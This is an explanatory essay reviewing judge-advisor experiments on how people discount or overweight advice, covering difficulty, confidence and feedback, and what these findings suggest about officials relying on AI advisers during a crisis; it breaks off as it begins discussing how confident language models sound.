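# Advice-taking under time pressure: what judge-advisor experiments suggest about officials and AI advisers in a crisis

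## How the experiments work and how far people discount advice

Advice-taking research studies how people use others' opinions when the final decision is their own. In its standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, an adviser gives an estimate or recommendation to a "judge", who makes the final decision. The judge may ignore the advice, adopt it or follow it in part. The adviser can be a person, a group or a computer program. Over some three decades, the most consistent finding has been that judges move towards advice less than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

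An official who consults an AI system is in the position of the judge in these experiments, who receives advice but makes the decision. In a crisis, the question is likely to be hard and time short, and the system's answer may be very confident. Experiments suggest that people take more advice on hard tasks and from confident advisers, and some find that people also do so under time pressure. These results raise the possibility that officials who ordinarily discount an AI adviser would come to depend on it in a crisis, either giving its advice too much weight or having no judgment of their own to compare it with. Nobody has shown this shift directly, and the relevant evidence is thin and mixed.

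### First estimate, advice, final estimate

Researchers usually trace the judge-advisor design to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). Until then, decision research had mostly looked at people deciding alone. According to Chang's *Is It Best to Have It All* (2014), Sniezek and Buckley wanted studies that captured the social side of important decisions. In the version that later became standard, the judge answers a question alone, sees the adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. Experimenters often pay a bonus for accuracy, so the judge has a reason to use good advice.

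Chang separates two kinds of task. In an estimate task, the judge names a quantity, such as the sales of a product or the probability of an event. In a choice task, the judge picks one of several options, and the natural measure is the switching rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing advice. Most of the numbers on discounting come from estimate tasks, because a quantity shows how far the judge moved as well as whether the judge moved.

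*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, about four in five of which used laboratory experiments. The typical participant is a student or another layperson who answers a series of quantitative questions, sees the unsolicited opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and revises within minutes. The participant has no past relationship with the adviser and expects no future one, and a bad answer loses the participant a small bonus. An official in a crisis, by contrast, may have worked with the same AI system for months and has to answer for the result. The review also covers research on managers and chief executives, but that work relies mainly on surveys, interviews and archives. It mostly examines whose advice people sought, and has much less on how much the advice changed their judgments.

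The standard measure of that movement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses that a stranger in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, the adviser estimates 163, and the judge settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 pounds toward the adviser's estimate, for a score of 5/13, or 0.38. Staying at 150 would score 0, and moving all the way to 163 would score 1.

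The fraction fails in several cases. If the judge and the adviser both guess 150, the denominator is zero and the weight has no value. Yet agreement can still affect the judge. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Context of advice* describes work by Moussaïd and colleagues in which advice close to the judge's own answer left the answer unchanged but raised the judge's confidence in it. An official whose AI adviser agrees with a half-formed view might act on it more boldly, and the weight of advice would not capture the change. Near agreement also causes problems. With a first estimate of 150, advice of 152 and a final estimate of 155, the weight is 2.5, which gives the experimenter very little information.

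Judges also sometimes move away from the advice. A final answer of 147 in the example gives −0.23, and researchers usually enter such cases as 0. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, note that this raises averages, since a judge who moves away from the advice counts the same as one who ignores it. The distortion is probably small, because in the first experiment of Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, the final estimate fell between the first estimate and the advice in over 95% of cases. A more basic limit is that the formula needs a first estimate, so it can't be used when a judge sees the advice before forming any view.

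### How much weight advice deserves

Whether a weight of 0.38 is high or low depends on how good the advice was. The benchmark is the deserved weight, which would make the judge's final error smallest on average, given how accurate the judge and adviser are.

For the simplest case the derivation takes a few lines. Suppose that neither judge nor adviser leans systematically high or low, so that their errors average out to zero, and that their errors are independent of each other. Call the variance of the judge's errors J and the variance of the adviser's errors A (variance is the average squared error, and its square root is the standard deviation). A judge who gives the advice a weight of w ends up with an error made of two parts, (1 − w) times the judge's own error plus w times the adviser's. Because the errors are independent, their variances simply add:

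expected squared error = (1 − w)² × J + w² × A

Raising w shrinks the judge's part and enlarges the adviser's. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which is where w × A = (1 − w) × J. Solving for w gives

deserved weight = J / (J + A)

The judge's error variance is in the numerator, so advice deserves more weight when the judge is less reliable. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the same formula slightly differently in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, also assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

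If judge and adviser are equally accurate, J equals A and the deserved weight is 0.5, so the judge should average the two estimates. If the judge's errors have twice the adviser's standard deviation, the judge's variance is four times as large, and the deserved weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The table shows a few cases, along with the error a judge would make by giving every adviser a weight of 0.3, roughly what people do in many experiments. Errors are standard deviations, in multiples of the adviser's.

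| Judge's error when alone | Deserved weight | Final error at the deserved weight | Final error at a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.12 |

A judge who habitually gives advice a weight of 0.3 loses almost no accuracy when the adviser is about equally good, but loses a lot when the adviser is much better. So a judge who moves from 0.3 to 0.8 on a hard question may be right to do so, and the increase alone is not evidence of dependence. Giving advice too much weight can also reduce accuracy. If the adviser's errors are twice the judge's own, a judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.8 ends up with an error 1.61 times what it would have been without advice.

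The formula changes if the adviser is biased, leaning consistently in one direction, or if judge and adviser tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if both rely on the same intelligence report. For the judge with twice the adviser's standard deviation, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors raises the weight the advice deserves from 0.8 to 1, because the judge's estimate no longer adds any information to the adviser's.

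Judges have to guess at the error variances, so Bednarik and Schultze's model lets the judge misperceive the ratio of the adviser's variance to the judge's own. In one of their examples, the judge perceives this ratio as three times its true value, and so gives the advice too little weight. If the adviser is as accurate as the judge, the advice gets a weight of 0.25, half the optimal weight. If the adviser has half the judge's standard deviation, the same mistake yields 0.57 instead of 0.8. Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting by perceived accuracy still beats a plain average over a wide range of such errors, provided that the real gap in ability is at least moderate. Where the gap is small or hard to detect, the judge does better to average the two estimates.

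### What people do

The standard demonstration of discounting is Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Three of its studies measured how much weight people gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. Judges estimated the dates of historical events, and some advisers were better than others. Judges gave the better advisers more weight even without feedback on their final answers, and feedback strengthened this effect. But they favoured their own estimates whether the adviser was good or poor. Giving a poor adviser little weight can be sensible, but Jaquiery notes that this is one of the studies where the deserved weight can be worked out, and the judges gave less than that.

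Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that judges quickly formed an opinion of an adviser and revised it unevenly, so an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. If this also holds for AI advisers, a system that made one conspicuous mistake in a quiet month might be trusted less in a crisis than its record warrants.

Yaniv's 2004 follow-up uses the same kind of question and gives a clearer view of how far people discount advice. In its first experiment, 30 students at the Hebrew University answered 15 questions about events of the last 300 years, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. They then saw each question again, with their own earlier answer beside an adviser's. The computer drew the advice at random from 50 answers given by earlier students. Each final answer with a better-than-average score earned a bonus of one shekel, about 30 cents. In the sample question that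 Yaniv prints, the judge's first answer is 1905 and the advice is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the ideal weight on the advice was 0.48.

Judges gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had a personal average below 0.5. The advisers were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the judges, with an average error of 49.6 years against 56.1. Yaniv also computed the best possible weight for each question, as with the canal, and these averaged 0.44, which is 0.17 more than the judges gave.

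Even so, the judges' average error dropped from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv calculated that if every judge had raised every weight by the missing 0.17, the further gain would have been only 3 to 6%, too small to distinguish from chance. As the second row of the table above shows, when judge and adviser are about equally able, the error changes slowly with the weight, and most of the benefit comes from taking the advice into account at all.

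Judges who knew less took more advice. Yaniv split the group by the accuracy of their first answers, and the better half gave advice a weight of 0.20 while the weaker half gave it 0.33. The weaker half moved further because they had more to gain, and a rough calculation suggests they were not more dependent on advice relative to its value to them. Alone, the better half missed by an average of 46.3 years and the weaker half by 66.0. If these errors are treated as standard deviations, the deserved-weight formula gives about 0.47 for the better half and 0.64 for the weaker half, so both gave advice around 0.3 less weight than it deserved.

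A second experiment, with 48 people, varied how far the advice lay from the judge's first answer. Knowledgeable judges gave a weight of 0.33 to advice about 24 years away, but only 0.17 to advice about 94 years away. Less knowledgeable judges gave advice a weight between 0.44 and 0.53 at every distance, close to an even split with their own answer. So people do not discount advice by a fixed amount. The effect of distance is less settled, since Jaquiery lists other experiments in which distant advice had more influence, and some in which moderately distant advice had the most.

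For a long time the field's rule of thumb was that people move 20 to 30% of the way towards advice. Yaniv cites that range from a 1997 experiment by Harvey and Fischer, and his own figure of 0.27 falls within it. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 measurements from 129 separate samples, 17,296 people in all, and found a higher weight of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42.

The old and new figures differ partly because many of the later experiments describe the adviser as an expert or present the advice as the average of many people's answers, which affects how much weight judges give it. Bailey and colleagues sorted the measurements by what judges learned about the adviser. The results were spread lopsidedly, which suggests that some studies finding low weights are missing from the literature, so they also estimated what the averages would be with those studies included.

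| What judges learned about the adviser | Pooled weight of advice | Weight after allowing for missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Suggested high quality | 0.48 | 0.41 |

When judges had neutral information about the adviser, they also gave advice more weight on matters of opinion or forecast (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). The questions that officials face in a crisis, about what an adversary intends or will do next, look much more like forecasts than questions of fact. Age, sex and national culture made no detectable difference. The weights vary widely around the pooled average of 0.39. Almost all of this variation comes from differences between studies and between conditions within the same study rather than from sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular person will do in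 a particular setting.

Bailey and colleagues compare their average weight on advice with 0.5 and conclude that people discount advice, perhaps by even more than the published studies imply. That comparison is fair where judge and adviser are equals, but it is harder to defend for the pool as a whole, because the researchers could establish how accurate the advice had been for only 35% of the measurements. A weight of 0.48 for an adviser who seems expert might be nearly right or far too low.

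The weight judges gave to advice could also be too high. How good the adviser appeared to be uniquely predicted the weight, and actual accuracy did not. Jaquiery describes an experiment by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which judges knew that their advice came from a random number generator, yet gave it about as much weight as advice from humans with no label of expertise. The random advice deserved no weight, so any positive weight was too much. In a stock-forecasting study by Önkal and colleagues, however, judges gave identical advice less weight when they believed it came from a statistical model than when they believed it came from a human expert. Labels can raise or lower the weight, and the label an official has in mind for an AI system is likely to matter a good deal.

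### What the average conceals

A mean weight of 0.3 is often an average of very different responses, rather than a sign that most people moved about a third of the way toward the advice. A judge can keep the first estimate, adopt the advice outright, or compromise. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% of all responses fell in the lowest band of weights (0 to 0.3), 22% in the highest (0.7 to 1) and 20% in the middle. In experiments by Soll and Larrick, which Bednarik and Schultze summarise, judges chose one estimate or the other in close to half of cases, averaged the two equally in about a fifth, and made unequal compromises in the rest.

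The mixture affects how much a given average weight improves accuracy. Suppose two groups of judges are exactly as accurate as their advisers, and both give advice a mean weight of 0.3. In the first group, every judge gives the advice a weight of 0.3, which cuts their typical error by 24%. In the second, 30% of judges adopt the advice completely and 70% decline it. This group gains no accuracy, because each judge ends up with a single estimate, and the advisers' estimates are no more accurate than the judges' own.

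If the average weight judges give to advice rises from 0.3 to 0.5 under time pressure, everybody might have moved a little further towards the advice, which would usually be an improvement, or half of the judges might now be adopting it outright. Individual responses therefore matter as well as the average. An official who has to authorise a strike or hold back may have no midpoint to choose, so that every response either rejects the advice or adopts it. The meta-analysis covers only numerical estimates, so its average of 0.39 does not carry over directly to such decisions.

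### Why people hold back

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. A judge who dates the canal to 1905 remembers something that led to that date, but sees the adviser's 1830 without the reasons behind it. This fits the finding that knowledgeable people discount more, since they can recall more support for their own answers. It also fits an experiment by Schultze and colleagues, again in Jaquiery's summary, in which judges discounted less after thinking of reasons why the advice might be right and more after thinking of reasons why it might be wrong. If Yaniv is correct, officials would discount advice less in an unfamiliar emergency, when they have few reasons for their own view, and less still when an AI system lays out its argument at length.

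A 2018 experiment by Trouche and colleagues challenges this view. They secretly swapped the labels, so that judges saw the adviser's number as their own first estimate and their own number as advice. Judges favoured whichever number they believed to be theirs. Jaquiery regards this as a serious problem for the view, because changing a label gives nobody new evidence about the canal. A defender of Yaniv could reply that people make up fresh reasons for any number they take to be their own. That may well be true, but then the sense of ownership comes before the reasons and explains most of the preference.

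Another explanation is that people think too well of their own judgment. Most drivers rate themselves as better than average, and most judges may do the same. A judge who thinks an equally accurate adviser's error variance is three times larger than it really is will give the advice a weight of 0.25, close to what Yaniv observed. Across many experiments, more confident judges also move less toward the advice. Yaniv doubted that overconfidence was the main cause, because judges in his studies adjusted sensibly to how much they knew. In 2011, Soll and Mannes had judges rate themselves against the adviser and found that they gave the advice too little weight even by the standard of their own ratings. Overconfidence probably accounts for some of the discounting, but it cannot account for all of it.

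Under both explanations, discounting is an error. Trouche and colleagues propose that it is a sensible precaution, because advisers outside the laboratory sometimes have interests of their own. For example, a colleague who wants the same promotion is a poor source of advice on whether to apply. One objection is that most advice is honest, so routinely discounting it should do more harm than good.

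Jaquiery's chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* tests this with simulations. In each of 100 generations, 1,000 agents made 60 estimates apiece with advice from one another, then reproduced in proportion to their accuracy. They passed on only how much weight they gave their own estimates. When all advice was honest, that weight evolved towards 50%. When advisers occasionally gave an extreme answer in the wrong direction, agents came to favour their own estimates. Bad advice on fewer than one occasion in a hundred was enough to raise the weight to 70 to 80%, the level usually seen in experiments with people, even though most agents in these runs never met a bad adviser. Advice with about 30% more noise than the agent's own estimate had the same effect. Agents also came to favour their own estimates to some degree when advice was honest and all were equally able, but they expressed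 confidence on different scales and some habitually overstated it.

The simulated agents could not learn about their advisers or notice that an answer was absurd, and the bad advice was very bad. Jaquiery acknowledges that subtler deception would have to be more common to produce the same result. The simulations make it plausible that caution is beneficial, but they do not show that caution is why students discount a stranger's guess about the Suez Canal. People are also more flexible than the agents were. In Soll and Mannes's experiment, judges gave more weight to advisers who were better than themselves and less to those who were worse, but they favoured their own estimates even when the adviser was better.

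If judges discount advice because they are wary of other people's motives, the size of the discount should depend on what they believe about the adviser's motives. An official may think an AI system has no interests of its own and discount its advice less. Or the official may distrust the company that built it, or suspect that an adversary has tampered with it, and discount its advice more than any human colleague's. The classic experiments cannot show which reaction is more likely, since almost all of their advisers were other students.

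## Advice on hard tasks

The questions officials face in a crisis are usually harder than their everyday ones, so it matters whether people discount advice less when a task is hard. Yaniv's results suggest that they do, since his less knowledgeable judges gave advice more weight. But those judges may also have differed from the others in ways besides knowledge. To isolate the effect of difficulty, an experimenter has to vary the difficulty of the same task. The best-known attempt is Gino and Moore's *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice* (2007), but its results are now in doubt.

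### Guessing weights from blurred photographs

In *The joint influence of Task Difficulty and Performance Feedback on Advice Utilization* (Wulf, 2020), participants estimated the weight of people in photographs, first alone and then with an adviser's estimate. The experimenters blurred some of the photographs to make the task hard. The advice was the best guess of a randomly chosen participant from previous rounds. It appeared automatically in the first study, while in the second participants had to press a button to see it. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true weight, as a measure of confidence. They received $10 for turning up and could win up to $20 for accuracy.

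LeCompte points out in *How Investors Do (or Don’t) Take Advice* that the advisers were generally no better informed than the judges. The best policy was therefore to average the two estimates. Blurring the pictures made the task harder for judge and adviser alike, so averaging was still best. The advice deserved a weight of about 0.5 whether the pictures were clear or blurred, and if people gave it different weights in the two conditions, at least one of those weights was wrong.

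The working-paper version, *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), reports that people gave advice too little weight on the easy pictures and too much on the hard ones, whether or not they had to ask for it. If that result were sound, it would be a clear laboratory case of people going from discounting advice to depending on it, with no change in how good the adviser was relative to the judge.

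The findings of *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* may not be sound. Co-author Don Moore wrote in November 2024 that he believes Francesca Gino collected, entered and analysed the data. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers who published with Gino record who collected the data for each study. He never had the raw data, and he reports that a replication failed to confirm the results. He is "unsure what to think" about whether the paper's claims are true. He does not say whether the replication found no effect of difficulty, or found that people took more advice on hard pictures without taking too much.

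Later work often cites Gino and Moore as evidence that people rely more on advice when a task is difficult. *Seeking advice*, for example, cites them when it argues that a hard question leaves a judge with less support for a first answer. These repeated citations can make the claim look better supported than it is, and other experiments are a better source for the size of the increase.

### Confidence in oneself and trust in the adviser

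Gino and Moore attributed their results to confidence. In LeCompte's summary, a hard task lowers people's confidence in themselves and raises their confidence in others, while an easy task does the opposite. Someone looking at a blurred photograph knows how little they can make out, and may forget that the adviser had the same trouble. In *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung note that recent models of individual and group decisions also treat confidence as a likely guide to when people seek others' views and how they use them.

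In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) measured judges' confidence in their own estimates separately from their trust in the advice, both on scales from 0 to 6. They recruited people in a university library in Shandong, China, and asked them to estimate how many coins were in the glass in each of six photographs, before and after seeing an adviser's estimate. Everyone received a notebook for taking part, and accurate estimates earned a second one. The trust rating covered only how accurate judges thought the advice was, not the adviser's intentions.

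Judges in the first study received no information about the adviser. In the second, about half of the judges saw blurred photographs. In the third, some judges were told that the adviser had trained on the task, and others were told that the adviser had not.

| Group | Judges | Weight of advice | Confidence in own estimates | Trust in the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: adviser not described | 50 | 0.24 | 3.43 | 2.22 |
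| Study 2: clear photographs | 45 | 0.36 | 3.52 | 3.37 |
| Study 2: blurred photographs | 49 | 0.45 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| Study 3: untrained adviser | 53 | 0.20 | 3.01 | 1.75 |
| Study 3: trained adviser | 51 | 0.51 | 3.22 | 3.88 |

Blurring the photographs raised the average weight of advice from 0.36 to 0.45, a difference that was barely statistically significant at the usual threshold. Wang and Du found that people discounted advice less on the hard task, but the average weight stayed below one half, so they did not find the overweighting that Gino and Moore reported.

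Wang and Du's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of this shift came from lower confidence. Blurring reduced confidence by half a point and left trust almost unchanged. In the second study, each point of confidence went with 0.05 less weight on advice, so the lost half-point accounts for about 0.025 of the total shift of 0.09, or a little over a quarter. Most of the rest remained after Wang and Du controlled for confidence and trust, though in a sample of 94 it could be due to chance. The test for an effect through confidence succeeded only narrowly. Confidence's true share may well be larger, because a short questionnaire measures it crudely. The experiment supports confidence as a link between difficulty and advice-taking, but does not show that it is the main one.

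Trust made more than three times as much difference as blurring. Judges gave the trained adviser a weight of 0.51 and the untrained one 0.20. Part of this gap may reflect the quality of the advice, because the "trained" estimates were more accurate. They were averages from 50 people who had practised with feedback, while the "untrained" estimates were averages from 50 who had not. Wang and Du concede that they cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the advice's quality. Judges also rated their trust after revising their answers, so some may have reported trust that matched what they had just done.

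Judges with blurred photographs and judges with an untrained adviser had the same average confidence, 3.01, but the first group gave the advice a weight of 0.45 and the second only 0.20. The comparison is loose because the groups took part in different studies, but it fits Wang and Du's main claim that both confidence and trust matter. People who doubt themselves still have to believe the advice is good. Wulf's own experiment is consistent with this. She had 103 people estimate the calories in pictures of food, and although they tended to underestimate their own performance, they took little advice.

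The table also gives reason to doubt Wang and Du's description of their judges as very confident, since average confidence in the first study was 3.43 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Those judges gave advice a weight of 0.24. The judges in the second study who saw clear photographs were almost equally confident but gave it a weight of 0.36. They trusted the advice more, perhaps because they had practised on two photographs with the right answers shown and could better recognise a plausible number.

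At the rate in the second study, confidence alone would have to fall by nearly three points, from 3.5 to below 1, to raise the weight on advice from 0.36 to 0.5. An increase in trust of less than two points would have the same effect. These figures extrapolate a long way from a small study of coin-counting, and nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear. But they suggest that a crisis that only shook an official's self-confidence would increase reliance on an AI adviser much less than one in which the official also came to think the adviser was unusually good.

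### When hard tasks make advice more valuable

Giving advice more weight on hard tasks is a mistake only if the advice does not deserve more weight there. How much it deserves depends on how large the judge's errors are relative to the adviser's, and advisers usually find hard tasks hard too. If difficulty doubles the typical error of both, the advice deserves the same weight as before.

In the table below, a judge and an adviser each have a typical error of 1 on an easy task. On the hard task, the judge's error doubles to 2, while the adviser's stays at 1, doubles to 2 or quadruples to 4. The last two columns compare a judge who keeps the weight on advice at 0.3 with one who raises it to 0.7.

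| Adviser's error on the hard task | Deserved weight | Final error at a weight of 0.3 | Final error at a weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.84 | 2.86 |

Raising the weight on advice from 0.3 to 0.7 helps the judge a great deal when the adviser copes with the hard task. It makes no difference when both find the task equally hard, since the two weights are equally far from the ideal of 0.5. When the adviser does much worse than the judge, a weight of 0.7 gives the judge a larger error than the 2 they would have made alone.

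Judges might feel equally unsure in all three cases. Their loss of confidence is a reasonable guide to their own error, but not to the adviser's. A judge who takes more advice whenever a question feels hard is therefore considering only their own likely error, when the decision also depends on the adviser's.

Gino and Moore's design corresponds to the second row of the table, because blurring affected judges and advisers alike. Wang and Du's is closer to the first. In their first study the advice missed the true number by 20%, and their second study seems to have used the same kind of advice for clear and blurred photographs. If so, blurring made the task harder only for the judges, and the move from 0.36 to 0.45 was an improvement. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people rely on advice too much when the task is also harder for the adviser. Judges trusted the advice equally with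 clear and blurred photographs, which was reasonable in this experiment but would be a mistake if the adviser had also seen blurred photographs.

An AI adviser could belong in any of the three rows. A system that can read thousands of intercepted messages in an hour may do well on a question that overwhelms an official, who should then rely on it more. But a system that has performed well on routine questions may fail badly in a situation unlike anything in its training data. The official would feel unsure in both cases, and could not tell from the system's record on routine questions which case applied.

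### Questions without a quick answer

Whether these results apply to foreign policy depends partly on what makes a question hard. Blurring makes the difficulty obvious because the judge can see that information is missing. Judging whether a rival government is bluffing may be just as hard without feeling hard, especially to an official who has held a firm view of that government for years. If difficulty makes people more open to advice mainly by lowering their confidence, it would not have that effect on such an official. It would be most likely to affect officials who knew they lacked expertise, such as those new to the post or responsible for a region they had never studied.

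Officials may also get less feedback than judges in the experiments did. Both experiments began with practice rounds, and in Wang and Du's second and third studies judges saw the true number after each round. They could therefore get some sense of how good they were at the task. It may take years to learn whether a foreign-policy judgment was right, and sometimes nobody finds out, because a government that acts on a warning cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. Officials then have little evidence with which to correct their confidence in themselves or their trust in the adviser.

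Combining opinions may also help less on hard tasks. Averaging works best when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Wulf illustrates this with Soll and Larrick's example of forecasting demand for a product. If true demand is 70 units, forecasts of 60 and 90 miss by 15 on average, but their mean, 75, misses by only 5. Forecasts of 50 and 60 also miss by 15 on average, but their mean, 55, misses by 15 too. Judges in Wang and Du's first study erred in one direction like this, undercounting the coins on average in all six photographs. An official and an AI system that rely on the same reports about an adversary may also err in the same direction, and a compromise between their views would then be little better than either.

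Hard questions also take longer. Wulf describes a visual search experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 13 participants became slower and less accurate as the task became harder. A deadline that leaves enough time for a routine question could therefore leave very little for a hard one, so difficulty and time pressure are likely to occur together in a crisis.

Finally, officials will often ask an AI system for its view, whereas most judges in these experiments received advice they had not requested. Wang and Du warn that their findings may not apply to people who ask for advice, because such people may have no first judgment, or little confidence in it, and may trust the advice more. According to LeCompte, participants in Gino and Moore's second study were, if anything, more attentive to advice they had sought, but that finding rests on the same data that Moore can no longer vouch for.

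## Why confident advisers are followed

Judges in Wang and Du's study gave a trained adviser far more weight than an untrained one. An official with an urgent question may know little about an adviser's training or record, but can always tell how sure the adviser sounds. That is a useful guide if the adviser sounds sure only when it is probably right. But the official may also move a long way towards the answer of an adviser that sounds sure about everything, even though its tone is then no guide to whether it is right.

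### The confidence heuristic

In early judge-advisor experiments, confident advisers had more influence (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). Sniezek and Van Swol found that judges also trusted such advisers more (*Trust, Confidence, and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System*, 2001). As Sah, Moore and MacCoun point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), the advisers in these studies expressed whatever confidence they felt, and the more confident ones were often more accurate. Sniezek and Van Swol also rewarded advisers when the judge was correct, and both sides knew it, so advisers had no reason to bluff. Judges who followed the more confident adviser may have been making good use of the information they had.

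Testing whether confidence itself persuades requires varying it independently of accuracy. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to assess two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident, so when the first put the chance at 65%, the second put it at 80%. They always agreed on the direction, so they were right equally often, on 18 of 24 stocks.

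In all three of Price and Stone's experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought an adviser had made. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

The students' preference for the overconfident adviser had some basis. When a stock rises, an 80% forecast looks better than a 65% one, so the overconfident adviser came closer to the outcome on 18 stocks and did worse on only six. Sah and colleagues add that the students made no forecasts of their own and apparently earned nothing for choosing well, so they had little reason to weigh the misses carefully.

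### Confidence with and without feedback

Sah and colleagues ran a stricter test in which judges guessed the weights of people in photographs, as in Gino and Moore's study. Moore, but not Gino, worked on both studies. The second of Sah and colleagues' two experiments had 377 participants, over 90% of them students.

Each judge saw five head-and-shoulders photographs. For each one, the judge spread 100% of probability over 14 ten-pound weight bands from 90 to 230 pounds, and the experimenters used the average as the judge's first estimate. The judge then read which band the adviser had chosen and how confident the adviser was in it, and could revise. The adviser had better information, supposedly from seeing a full-body picture. Accurate estimates earned up to two tickets per photograph in a lottery for a $100 prize.

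Each judge had one fictional adviser. Confident advisers were 85 to 100% sure of each answer, and unsure advisers were 25 to 35% sure. Some advisers of each type always named the right weight band, and others always missed by two to four bands, or roughly 20 to 40 pounds. One group of judges learned after each photograph how far off their adviser had been, another learned nothing, and a third could give up a lottery ticket to find out.

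| Feedback on the adviser | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to unsure advisers | Weight given to accurate and inaccurate advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 and 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 and 0.79 |
| One lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 | No reliable difference |

With free feedback, judges relied on advisers' accuracy, and the small difference in the weight they gave to confident and unsure advisers could have been chance. Without feedback, they could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and they adopted confident advice almost completely. All the weights judges gave to advice are well above the pooled average of 0.39, probably because judges thought the adviser had seen a better picture. The measure may also slightly overstate these weights, because it counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it.

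The deserved-weight formula gives a rough idea of whether 0.93 was too much. Suppose a judge's own guesses are typically off by 15 pounds and errors follow a normal curve. An adviser who is justifiably 95% sure that the answer falls within a ten-pound band has a typical error of about 2.6 pounds and deserves a weight of 0.97. An adviser who is justifiably 30% sure has a typical error of about 13 pounds and deserves 0.57. The judges gave 0.93 and 0.60, much as if they had accepted the advisers' stated confidence.

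Relying heavily on confident advisers would be a good policy if they were honest and well calibrated, but some of the confident advisers were wrong by around 30 pounds every time. A judge who gave one of them a weight of 0.93 would typically be off by about 28 pounds, nearly twice the error of guessing alone.

Judges relied on confident advisers more than their reported trust would suggest. Afterwards, they rated their advisers on statements such as "I trusted my advisor". Confident, accurate advisers scored 4.41 when feedback had confirmed their accuracy, but only 3.54 when judges had no feedback. Yet judges gave their advice almost the same weight, 0.84 with feedback and 0.89 without. An official who claims to treat an AI system's confident statements with caution may be following them anyway, and a survey of officials' trust would not reveal this.

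Judges who had to pay for feedback could have protected themselves by buying it, but only 44% ever did. They bought it on 32% of photographs when the adviser was unsure, and on 13% when the adviser was confident. Judges who never bought feedback gave confident advisers a weight of 0.83 and unsure ones 0.42, while those who did buy it gave both about 0.67. Because judges chose whether to buy, the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Even so, the pattern is worrying for a crisis, when checking takes time. Officials may be least likely to check an AI system's most confident claims, which would do the most damage if they were wrong.

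### Learning that an adviser was confidently wrong

Confidence can backfire once people know that an adviser was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues studied this with witness testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). An error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure about it, and after an error a less confident witness could seem more credible than a confident one. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (2008), MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. They concluded that people presume a speaker's confidence is justified until they see evidence of how well it matches the speaker's accuracy, and then go by that evidence.

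Ratings in Sah and colleagues' first experiment, with 184 judges and free feedback, followed the same pattern. Judges rated advisers who had been confident and wrong at 2.23, and those who had been unsure and wrong at 2.84. When they used the advice, however, judges gave inaccurate advisers less weight than accurate ones (0.54 against 0.84), but gave the confident inaccurate advisers no less weight than the unsure ones. Exposed overconfidence therefore damaged an adviser's reputation more than their influence, and 0.54 is still a high weight for someone who has been wrong five times in a row.

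In the second half of the experiment, every adviser was right, but judges had no feedback and kept giving less weight to advisers who had been wrong earlier.

Officials can learn that an adviser is overconfident only by checking enough of its answers. Suppose an AI system claims to be 95% sure of every answer but is right only 70% of the time. Its first three answers have a 34% chance of all being correct, and an official who checked them would then trust it more than before. In a crisis, officials may not be able to check even three answers, since foreign-policy judgments can take years to verify.

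Judging calibration also takes attention, because people have to remember both how sure the adviser was and whether the adviser was right. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults lost trust in poorly calibrated informants, but children of five and six did not. Adults became worse at using information about calibration when they had to do a second task at the same time. Officials handling several urgent problems at once could have the same difficulty, although a second task in a laboratory is a much milder burden than an emergency.

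Officials could do some of this learning beforehand, in exercises and routine work. How much it helped would depend on how well the system's calibration held up on unfamiliar questions. Officials without that experience might have to rely on someone else's description of the system, like the labels "extensively tested" and "still being tested" in the aircraft experiments discussed later.

### How sure language models sound

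A language model's answer has two signs of confidence: its wording and the probability the model assigns to it, which users don't normally see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in experiments with 301 people.

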